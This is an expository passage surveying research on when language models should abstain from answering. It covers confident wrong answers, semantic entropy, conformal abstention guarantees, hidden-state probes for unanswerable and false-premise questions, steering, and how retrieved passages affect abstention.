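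Asking again on a different day does not reveal an outdated figure either if the chatbot repeats it. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the replies to 22 of the questions. They found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

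### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) used questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model had answered correctly on all six attempts, five of them sampled. This ruled out the explanation that the model repeats a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. The researchers then put a short introduction before each question, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project. The model now sometimes answered incorrectly, and the researchers measured its certainty using the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

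For each measure, they chose the threshold that gave the fewest mistakes, counting both confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classified as confident.

These cases are too consistent to be random fluctuation. The researchers used two different introductions and compared the questions on which each produced a confident error. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and token probability as the measure of confidence, 28% of the questions in either group were in both, compared with 5% for wrong answers drawn at random.

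Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seemed to make Mistral more confident in its wrong answers. About 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

All these errors are W cases, because the model had shown that it could answer the questions. A model can therefore give a wrong answer with high confidence even when the question is answerable and the model has the relevant knowledge.

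### How many errors agreement still catches

The figures from Simhi and colleagues can also support the use of confidence thresholds. If 10% to 40% of the wrong answers pass a threshold, it stops the other 60% to 90%, although it also withholds some right answers.

Farquhar and colleagues similarly defend their method by arguing that confabulations must be one of the main kinds of error, because a classifier trained on hidden states could in principle detect every kind and yet did worse than semantic entropy. This is suggestive, but the classifier was simple and was trained on at most 400 examples per dataset, so it may have missed errors that a better one would find.

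*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe trained to predict whether an answer would be correct. On TriviaQA, the better method depended on the model. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral 8B (0.823 against 0.750), while the probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844). The two tied at 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B. For many questions, Qwen's sampled answers agreed completely, and these included both correct answers and hallucinations.

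Whether catching most errors is enough depends on how low the risk has to be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Its samples agree completely on 50 of the questions, including six of the wrong ones. A system that answers only when all the samples agree catches 24 of the 30 errors and cuts the risk from 30% to 12%. For many uses, that would be worthwhile. But complete agreement is the strictest possible threshold, so a developer who needs a risk of 5% cannot reach it with this score.

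Phillips and colleagues found such a floor in practice. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, entropy-based scores reduced the risk to 15% only when the system abstained on nearly every question. Combining these scores with the correctness probe lowered the floor.

Across four models and three datasets, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five of the twelve cases and lowered it in the other seven. It helped Qwen on all three datasets, as expected if semantic entropy was missing many of that model's errors because the sampled answers all agreed. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. All four models were small, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters.

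### Conformal abstention

A developer still has to choose the threshold. Conformal abstention uses held-out questions with known answers to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on the average error rate. In the version by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, Google's Gemini Pro gives its most likely answer, then samples ten more. The system asks the model whether each sample matches the first answer, and abstains if the number of matches is below the threshold.

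To set λ, the developer chooses a maximum error rate α and runs the system on *n* held-out questions. The threshold is the lowest λ for which

(number of wrong answers given + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 99 held-out questions and α at 10%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. The added 1 is for the next question, which is counted as wrong in advance, so at most ten of the 100 questions have wrong answers. If the next question could equally well have been any of the 100, the chance that it is one of those ten is at most 10%. The rule also requires a minimum amount of data. For α at 5%, 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) must be no more than 0.05, so with fewer than 19 held-out questions the system has to abstain on everything.

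Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, which Gemini often answered at length. With 3,200 held-out questions and α at 10%, the system that counted matches abstained on 11.2% of questions and gave wrong answers to 6.5%. The system that used token probability instead abstained on 21.9% and gave wrong answers to 8.4%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well. The problems token probability has with length and wording would suggest this pattern.

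### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. It does not limit risk, the share of wrong answers among those given. In the token-probability test, 8.4% of all questions received a wrong answer, which is within the limit, but the risk was 10.8%. A system that answers only 10% of questions could get all of those wrong and still satisfy a 10% limit.

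The reason for this choice is that the proof relies on a mathematical property: raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers. It can, however, increase the risk. In the ten-question table, moving the threshold from 0.84 to 0.90 removes a correct answer, so the risk rises from 25% to 33% while the number of wrong answers stays at one.

The limit also holds only on average across the held-out sets a developer might draw, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that exceeds it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested stricter rules designed to hold for 95% of such sets. One of them abstained on practically everything until it had hundreds of held-out questions. With thousands, the best stricter rule performed about as well as the basic one.

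A guaranteed average error rate also doesn't make confident errors detectable, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with 100 questions, six wrong answers have complete agreement. If those 100 were the held-out questions and α were 5%, the system could satisfy the rule only by always abstaining.

The guarantee depends on the held-out and future questions being exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. This assumption can fail when the questions change. For example, at the same confidence, Kamath and colleagues' reader was far less reliable on other datasets than on SQuAD.

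Unanswerable questions can also invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a developer sets the threshold using only answerable questions, and the system gives wrong answers to 8% of them. After release, one question in five is unanswerable, and the model gives a consistent false answer to half of those. The overall error rate becomes 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 50% = 16.4%, above a limit of 10%. To keep the guarantee, the held-out set would need unanswerable questions of the kinds that users ask, in about the same proportion. Even then, a single limit would not control how errors are split between answerable and unanswerable questions. Separate limits would require a score that distinguishes the two.

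## Reading answerability from a model's hidden states

Comparing repeated samples cannot reveal that an answer is unsupported if the model gives the same answer every time. The model's internal computation may still differ from when it gives a supported answer. At every layer, the model represents each input token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict properties such as answerability from these numbers. If the probe is accurate, a system can use it to decide whether to abstain before generating anything.

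### The first probes for unanswerable questions

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory Unanswerablity*, tested three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Each question came with a text and counted as unanswerable if the text did not answer it. They made some Natural Questions items unanswerable by pairing the question with the most similar wrong paragraph from the same Wikipedia article.

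They scored detection with F1, which here combines precision and recall for the label "unanswerable" and does not measure word overlap. The table gives the range over the three models. The first row follows from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| Way of deciding | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |
| The model's reply to an ordinary prompt | 37.3–46.3 | 5.7–21.8 | 6.8–17.1 |
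| Its reply when the prompt mentions that a question may be unanswerable | 85.4–92.3 | 83.9–85.6 | 54.1–74.7 |
| A probe, with the ordinary prompt | 82.8–90.4 | 85.5–87.3 | 75.5–78.3 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions, yet a probe could distinguish many of them from answerable ones. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state for the first generated token, trained on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. Probes trained on the first layer instead, where the model has not yet combined a token with its context, scored below 50 on every dataset. The result on Natural Questions is less impressive than it looks, because declining every question already scores 81.6.

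A sentence in the prompt worked nearly as well as the probe on two of the datasets, and slightly better on SQuAD 2.0. The probe had a clear advantage only on MuSiQue. The sentence also lowered word-overlap F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Slobodkin and colleagues transformed the hidden states of one model, Flan-UL2, to remove any linear trace of answerability while changing as little else as possible. The model's own detection F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the information affects whether it declines to answer. Exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the transformation affected more than the decision to decline.

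### Finding a direction

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva used a simpler detector. They worked with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and prompted both to reply "unanswerable" when the passage did not contain the answer. For each layer and each of the last few token positions before the reply, they computed a candidate direction:

direction = mean hidden state on unanswerable questions − mean hidden state on answerable questions

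To choose among the candidates, they added each one to the model's hidden states on a separate set of questions and measured how much more likely the model became to decline. Their measure was the average of

ln (p ÷ (1 − p))

where *p* is the probability that the reply starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The winning directions came from near the middle of each model, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

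The same direction then serves as a detector. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a mean of (1, 2) on answerable questions and (4, 6) on unanswerable ones. The direction is the difference between the means, (3, 4), scaled to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8). A new question with the hidden state (3, 5) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The two means score 2.2 and 7.2, so a threshold halfway between them, at 4.7, marks the new question as unanswerable. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and Lavi and colleagues use labelled questions to choose the threshold instead of taking the midpoint.

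The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each method detected. The questions in RepLiQA are about documents written for the dataset, which a model cannot have seen in training.

| Model and method | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary prompt | 30.1 | 15.4 | 47.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama, prompt that invites it to decline | 57.3 | 41.9 | 63.7 | 89.1 |
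| Llama, direction | 80.3 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemma, ordinary prompt | 24.4 | 8.4 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemma, prompt that invites it to decline | 64.9 | 33.1 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemma, direction | 81.6 | 90.7 | 83.4 | 71.9 |

The direction helped most on RepLiQA, where both models answered more than half of the unanswerable questions even when invited to decline. On MuSiQue, prompting detected more unanswerable questions than the direction did. With prompting, however, Llama also abstained unnecessarily on many questions, and the direction had the higher F1 averaged over both classes (77.1 against 69.6). For Gemma, prompting had the higher average F1 (79.2 against 75.9).

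### Using a direction on other datasets

Lavi and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe for comparison. On the dataset its training questions came from, the probe detected slightly more unanswerable questions than the direction did. On other datasets, its detection rate fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

That average includes some serious failures. With the SQuAD 2.0 direction and threshold, Llama's detector caught 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue but accepted only 16.4% of the answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction had the opposite problem on SQuAD 2.0, where it caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions. After the researchers reset the thresholds using labelled questions from the new dataset, the SQuAD 2.0 direction caught 76.7% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions and accepted 77.2% of its answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction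 caught 78.1% and accepted 87.0% on SQuAD 2.0.

The researchers inspected 100 of the detector's remaining mistakes, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions, and judged the dataset's label wrong in 26. Eighteen of those came from Natural Questions. One question asks where in the body the ileum is. It is labelled "unanswerable", although the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. Many such errors probably come from choosing the most similar wrong paragraph. The direction caused 53 of the 100 mistakes, and most of the others involved unclear questions or passages.

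### Steering a model towards declining

Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states during generation. At the strongest setting that Lavi and colleagues tried, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the direction reduced those rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction clearly influences whether a model declines, but adding a fixed amount of it makes the model decline almost every question. A system therefore still needs the detector to choose which questions to decline.

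The best direction for detecting a property may be a poor one for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The range ran from the difference between the class means to a direction that also accounts for how widely the hidden states vary within each class and usually classifies better. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the means did, at the same level of disruption to unrelated text.

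They also steered the models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The models gave one main answer and five samples for each question. When none of the six was right, the researchers called the error uncertain if at most two samples repeated the main answer, and confident if at least four did. Steering raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones, so it largely missed the errors that repeated sampling also misses. It did little harm to correct answers, raising the abstention rate on those questions by 1 to 7 points.

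### Confidence and answerability on the same questions

In the terms of the ten-question example, PopQA errors are all W cases, while Lavi and colleagues' direction targets U cases. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured both on the same questions, using five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B.

The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset built by Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* to test whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer. Its 1,032 unanswerable questions come from websites such as Quora, and three annotators agreed that each was unanswerable. They include open scientific questions ("Are we alone in the universe"), matters of taste and philosophical puzzles. Its 2,337 answerable questions come from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The dataset supplies no passages,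 so support for an answer is judged against what is known in the world.

Wagner took 150 questions of each kind for most models and asked for answers of a few words. The measures of answer confidence were the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the model's first-token distribution. The hidden state came from the end of the prompt, before the answer began. Wagner trained the same type of classifier separately on the two confidence measures and on the hidden state, once to predict whether the answer would be correct and once to predict whether the question was answerable. The table gives the AUROCs.

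| Source and target | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, correct answer (C against W) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, answerable question (C and W against U) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, correct answer | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerable question | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

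Confidence was useful for predicting whether an answer would be correct, but it was a poor predictor of whether the question was answerable. It was no better at predicting answerability in larger models, and its AUROC was lowest in the 14B model. Hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly at every model size, and they also predicted correctness well in the three larger models. Wagner did not test semantic entropy, so the finding about confidence applies only to scores computed from a single answer.

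The average scores of the three groups explain the pattern. These are for Gemma, in standardised units:

| Group | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| C: answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| W: answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| U: unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

With confidence on the horizontal axis and answerability on the vertical axis, C is at the top right, W at the top left and U at the bottom left. A confidence threshold separates C from the other two groups but does little to separate W from U, because their confidence is almost the same. If anything, Gemma was slightly more confident on unanswerable questions than on those it got wrong. In the other four models, the gap in confidence between W and U was also much smaller than the gap between C and W.

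The probe's training labels could have produced part of this result, because they put C and W in one class and gave the probe no reason to separate them. Wagner therefore trained another version on C and U questions only. This version still grouped unseen W questions with C questions. It separated W from U with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, but C from W with only 0.60 to 0.70, so the hidden states themselves group wrongly answered questions with correctly answered ones.

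### How much of the signal is wording

Much of the 0.99 AUROC comes from how the SelfAware questions are phrased, so the score overstates how well the models' hidden states distinguish unanswerable questions. Question websites and trivia datasets use different words. In Wagner's experiment, a classifier that counts how often each word appears in a question, without using a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Kamiński and colleagues got 0.94 with a similar classifier that gives more weight to rare words.

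The models' hidden states contain more information about answerability than the words alone. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that the words could predict, probes still reached 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware. Word cues are also more of a problem in datasets of unknowable questions than in reading comprehension. In their MuSiQue test set, each question appeared twice, once with a passage that answered it and once without, so word counts did no better than guessing. The probes did far better.

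Wagner also looked for a signal that still works when the wording of questions changes. In one test, Gemma answered ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. The probe trained on SelfAware separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.98 on SelfAware, so it transferred only partly. Answer confidence did better, at 0.90, because Gemma was less confident when a question contained an invented name. Low confidence can therefore reveal some unanswerable questions, but not those the model answers with high confidence.

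Another set of tests used questions about the capitals, languages and currencies of real countries, some well known and some obscure, such as Nauru. Internal signals detected the obscure ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for confidence. These questions all have answers, however, so the tests show that hidden states can reveal gaps in a model's own knowledge but add no evidence about questions that have no answer.

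Some models can also report answerability when asked. On SelfAware, a model's stated probability that it could answer a question correctly had an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma, 0.81 for Llama, and only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

### Real questions with false premises

A better test needs answerable and unanswerable questions from the same people. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains questions from an online forum. A quarter of them have a false presupposition, and annotators wrote a correction for each of these. Wagner used 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 sound ones from the same forum. The answers are long explanations, which are hard to grade automatically, so this experiment compares only sound and false premises, without separate C and W groups.

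| Signal | AUROC over the five models |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence, with a trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Counting the words in the question | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, with a trained classifier | 0.69–0.73 |
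| Hidden state, with a difference-of-means direction | 0.74–0.78 |
| Hidden state, with the probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |

The models' confidence was almost useless for detecting false premises, because they answered false-premise questions as fluently as sound ones. Asking them directly whether the premise was sound helped little. Qwen 7B's average probability that it was sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise questions. Hidden states gave the best signal, but it was far weaker than on SelfAware. Lavi and colleagues saw a similar drop with their reading-comprehension directions, which had F1 scores of 71–79 on SelfAware and 59–62 on CREPE.

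False premises are probably harder to detect because a reader cannot recognize them from the question alone and has to know the fact that contradicts the premise. Yu and colleagues found that question-answering systems could identify a question's presuppositions moderately well but struggled to judge whether they were true. If a model never learned the relevant fact, its hidden states cannot contain the contradiction.

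A filter with an AUROC of about 0.7 also rejects many sound questions if it is set to block most false-premise ones. When Wagner set thresholds meant to let through at most 15% of the false-premise questions, the four models that passed a statistical check kept only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

### Checking premises only when a probe raises doubt

Wagner also tested whether a probe could be used to decide when a model should correct a premise, using 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions that were not used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 8B never openly challenged a false premise. An alternative prompt told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering. In the gated version, Llama got this prompt only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most doubtful.

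| Policy | False premises challenged | Sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Always asking for a challenge | 74% | 57% |
| Asking on a random selection of questions | 26% | 20% |
| Asking when the probe raises doubt | 42% | 14% |

The instruction made the model much more likely to object but hardly better at judging when to object. Some of its objections were new hallucinations. For example, it answered one sound question by stating that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen 7B did worse, challenging 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones. The probe lowered these rates to 41% and 16%.

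Precision in the usual sense, the share of challenges that are justified, rose from 56% to 75% on Llama's balanced test set, although Wagner describes the gain as a tripling of precision. Real questions are less balanced. If a quarter of 1,000 questions had a false premise, as in CREPE, the gated system would challenge 105 of the 250 false premises and 105 of the 750 sound ones, so half of its challenges would be mistaken. Always asking for a challenge would be worse, with about 185 justified challenges and 428 mistaken ones.

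A model may also be right to challenge a question but wrong about what the error is. In an automatic comparison, only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched the annotators' corrections, although the comparison probably missed some correct challenges that were worded differently.

### A threshold for each kind of error

Since confidence and hidden states capture different things, a system can require both. Wagner proposed answering only if

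answerability score ≥ τ₁ and answer confidence ≥ τ₂

The first condition is meant to prevent answers to unanswerable questions (U), and the second to prevent wrong answers to answerable ones (W). Wagner set separate limits for the two, allowing the system to answer at most 15% of the U questions and at most 50% of the W questions, and tried to keep as many C questions as possible within those limits. Conformal abstention instead sets one limit on wrong answers of every kind.

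The procedure splits the questions into three parts. The system learns its scores and thresholds on the first part. On the second, Wagner counts how many U and W questions the system answers and calculates how high the true answer rates could plausibly be. The third part is used to measure how many correct answers the system still gives.

Suppose the system answers none of 41 unanswerable questions. If its true rate of answering them were *r*, the chance of this would be (1 − *r*)⁴¹, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 7%. The upper bound on the rate is therefore about 7%, below the limit of 15%. The thresholds pass if the bounds for both kinds of error are within their limits. Together, the two bounds have 90% confidence.

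Wagner compared four policies, and all of them passed at the 8B model size. The fused policy in the table combines the two scores into one with a trained formula and applies a single threshold.

| Policy for Llama 8B | U answered, of 41 | W answered, of 18 | C answered, of 16 | Share of C kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0 | 1 | 5 | 31% |
| Answerability only | 0 | 2 | 7 | 44% |
| Two thresholds | 0 | 3 | 12 | 75% |
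| Fused score | 0 | 3 | 13 | 81% |

With confidence alone, staying within the limit on unanswerable questions required a threshold so strict that it lost 11 of the 16 correct answers. Adding the answerability score allowed a looser confidence threshold. The fused score did best, but by only one question.

Wagner argues that only the two-threshold policy gives a separate bound for each kind of error. This advantage is doubtful, because the paper's results also include separate bounds for the fused score. Two thresholds do give a reason for each abstention, which helps the system choose between, say, asking for clarification and running a search.

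Among the other models, the two-threshold policy passed only on Qwen 14B, where it kept 8 of 17 correct answers. Wagner calls it the only policy to pass on that model, but in the detailed results the answerability threshold alone also passed, keeping 6. When Wagner repeated the procedure for Llama with 100 random splits of the questions, the two-threshold policy passed in 68 of them and kept an average of 59% of the correct answers, rather than 75%. On the three smaller models, it passed in 18 to 32 of 100 splits.

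The 50% limit on W questions is also lenient. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so out of 100 such questions, a system that keeps 75% of the C cases gives about 32 correct answers. At the upper bound of 38% for its W rate, it would also give 22 wrong answers, for a risk of about 41% before counting any unanswerable questions. Wagner could not have shown that a much tighter limit held, because with only 18 W questions the upper bound is 15% even if the system answers none of them.

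All of these results come from SelfAware, where a question's wording often reveals that it is unanswerable. The first threshold would have a much weaker signal on questions like those in CREPE, and no one has yet measured how well the combined policy performs on them.

### Probes compared with a line in the prompt

Kamiński and colleagues compared using a probe with simply telling the model that it may decline, testing four current models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes decided whether to abstain on questions from datasets not used in training. A response counted as correct if it gave the right answer or abstained on an unanswerable question. Overall, the models responded correctly on 32% to 43% of questions with no help, 52% to 61% with the probe, and 58% to 66% with a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary.

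The probe lost mainly because of its threshold. The researchers checked each dataset separately for two of the models and found that the system abstained on 94% to 99% of the maths questions and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within most datasets, the probe's scores still ranked the questions better than chance.

A probe can be applied during the reasoning of models that reason at length before answering. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that stops the reasoning and tells the model to abstain once the probe's estimate passes a threshold. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 79.2% abstention accuracy with this method, compared with 79.4% when it was only prompted to stop if information was missing.

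Probes take little extra computation because they need no additional samples and read hidden states that the model computes anyway. They are harder to combine with steering, because steering changes the hidden states they read. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *You Only Pass Once*, where they tried to improve a model's answers and decide whether it should abstain in a single pass. They trained a small added component to reconstruct the original hidden state from the altered one, which removed 63% of the interference in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

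Using a probe requires access to the model's internals. Companies that run closed models have this access, but their customers usually don't and can only ask the model what is wrong. Ren and colleagues asked 18 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, to say whether a question lacked a definite answer or was beyond their own ability. On knowledge questions, Gemini scored 72.0 F1 at recognising questions without a definite answer but only 29.0 at recognising its own limits, and most of the other models showed a similar gap. The unanswerable knowledge questions also came from SelfAware, so their wording may have helped the models recognise them. Wagner's probes, which gave the best results for separating W from U, were tested only on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and there are no comparable results yet for the largest models.

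### Why the model answers anyway

It is puzzling that a model still answers a question when its hidden states show that the question is unanswerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first token of each reply, they took the score of the most likely token to begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token to begin an abstention. The sign of this margin correctly predicted whether the full reply would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases. The margin was positive, indicating an answer, for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

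The margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's components, because each component adds its output to a running total. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to make the model answer the answerable questions and decline the unanswerable ones. Typically, only about 5% of the components had a consistent effect. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, whose contributions were often too small to reverse the total.

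Strengthening the answer-promoting components by a factor of ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening the abstention-promoting components, even by a factor of 1,000, did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. Removing the answer-promoting components made the models more likely to answer, with 31.7% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changing the other way. This would be surprising if the two groups only pushed the model in opposite directions. The answer-promoting components also seem to help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

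A small classifier that took the contributions of these components as separate inputs chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, an improvement of 12.2 percentage points over using the margin. It also cut unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The model evidently loses some of the information about answerability when it adds the contributions together.

According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that circuits that respond to a "known entity" can override this default, sometimes wrongly. A model may recognise a person's name without having learned the fact the user wants. If it answers anyway, the error would be a wrong answer to an answerable question, a kind of error that Nguyen and colleagues left out of their study.

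## When retrieved passages do not contain the answer

Many question-answering systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component picks out the passages from a collection of documents that seem most relevant to the question. The system adds these passages to the prompt, and a language model uses them to write an answer.

Retrieval can recreate the situation in SQuAD 2.0, because the search component ranks passages by how well they match the question and so returns relevant-looking text even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example from the game *Minecraft*. A player asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, and the retrieved wiki pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Like the whale passage, the pages mention several things of the right type, but not the one in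 the question.

Unlike a SQuAD reader, a language model may have learned the answer in training. For example, a model trained on recent enough text might know that copper horse armour provides 4 points. So knowing that the passages lack the answer is no longer enough to determine whether the system should abstain.

### Passages only, or memory as well

A developer can choose between two policies. A passage-only policy makes the system abstain whenever the retrieved text does not support an answer. A memory policy also lets the system answer from what the model learned in training, if it is confident enough.

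A hospital that wants answers from a patient's record needs the passage-only policy because the model's memory is useless for this. A company whose staff ask about its current leave rules needs it too, because the model's memory may be out of date. The policy also lets users check each answer against its source. Someone asking a general assistant about well-known facts would usually prefer the memory policy, because the model can still answer from memory when the search fails.

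Telling a model to answer only from retrieved passages can make it decline many questions it could otherwise answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model on questions about well-known people and things, of which it answered 83.7% correctly without any passages. When the prompt told it to answer only from the context and supplied three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Asked what team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with the passages it retrieved. In *MuninAI* (2026), Qwen models also declined when the retrieved abstracts lacked the answer, including on some questions they answered correctly without the abstracts.

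The memory policy relies on answer confidence, which can be high when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a model trained with rewards for answering questions it gets right and abstaining on the rest learns the limits of its own knowledge, whichever passages are in the prompt. They argue that a system should judge separately whether the passages answer a question, because that depends only on the question and the passages.

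### Removing and replacing the passage

*Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) reports an early experiment showing how strongly models react to the text they receive. The researchers gave six models questions from SQuAD 2.0 and three scientific datasets, and asked them to answer from the documents or reply "Unanswerable" if unsure. They then removed the passage or replaced it with one from another question, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of SQuAD 2.0 questions on which each model abstained.

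| Model | Answerable, original passage | Answerable, no passage | Answerable, random passage | Unanswerable, original passage | Unanswerable, no passage | Unanswerable, random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.7 | 59.5 | 99.5 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 99.2 |
| Vicuna | 21.1 | 49.4 | 94.9 | 64.9 | 60.2 | 96.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 4.4 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 85.0 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 13.3 | 84.1 | 24.9 | 21.3 | 84.2 |
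| GPT-3.5 | 3.7 | 40.8 | 99.2 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 99.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 99.8 |

Every model abstained more often when given an irrelevant passage than when given no passage. This is likely because the models answered from memory when they had no passage, but took an irrelevant one as a sign that the documents would not help.

The models declined to answer much less often when the passage was relevant to the question. GPT-3.5 declined 99.2% of the unanswerable questions when given a random passage but only 53.3% when given the original one. The question writers had made sure that the original passage contained a plausible wrong answer. A search component is built to return relevant passages, so the figures for random passages overstate how often a RAG system would abstain after a failed search.

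Yes-or-no questions were an exception. The researchers used only this type from BioASQ, and no model abstained when given a random passage. GPT-3.5 tended to answer "no" instead.

### A definition of sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to testing retrieved text for relevance. It defines a question *Q* with retrieved text *C* as having sufficient context if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* is the kind of thing the question asks for, such as a location for a question about a birthplace.

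A passage can be sufficient even if the model must combine several facts from it, but not if the model must assume a missing one. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Text that leaves several answers open is also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would show that the country is France.

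Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it works on live questions. However, a passage that states a false answer also counts as sufficient, so a sufficiency check can only detect when an answer is missing.

Joren and colleagues automated the check by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. They tested this rater on 115 questions and passages that people had labelled by hand, many of them chosen to be difficult. It agreed with the human label 93.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for FLAMe, a smaller model trained to evaluate text. Checking whether the passage contained the reference answer reached 80.9%, but a live system has no reference answer. With only 115 examples, the Gemini rater's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 87% and 96%.

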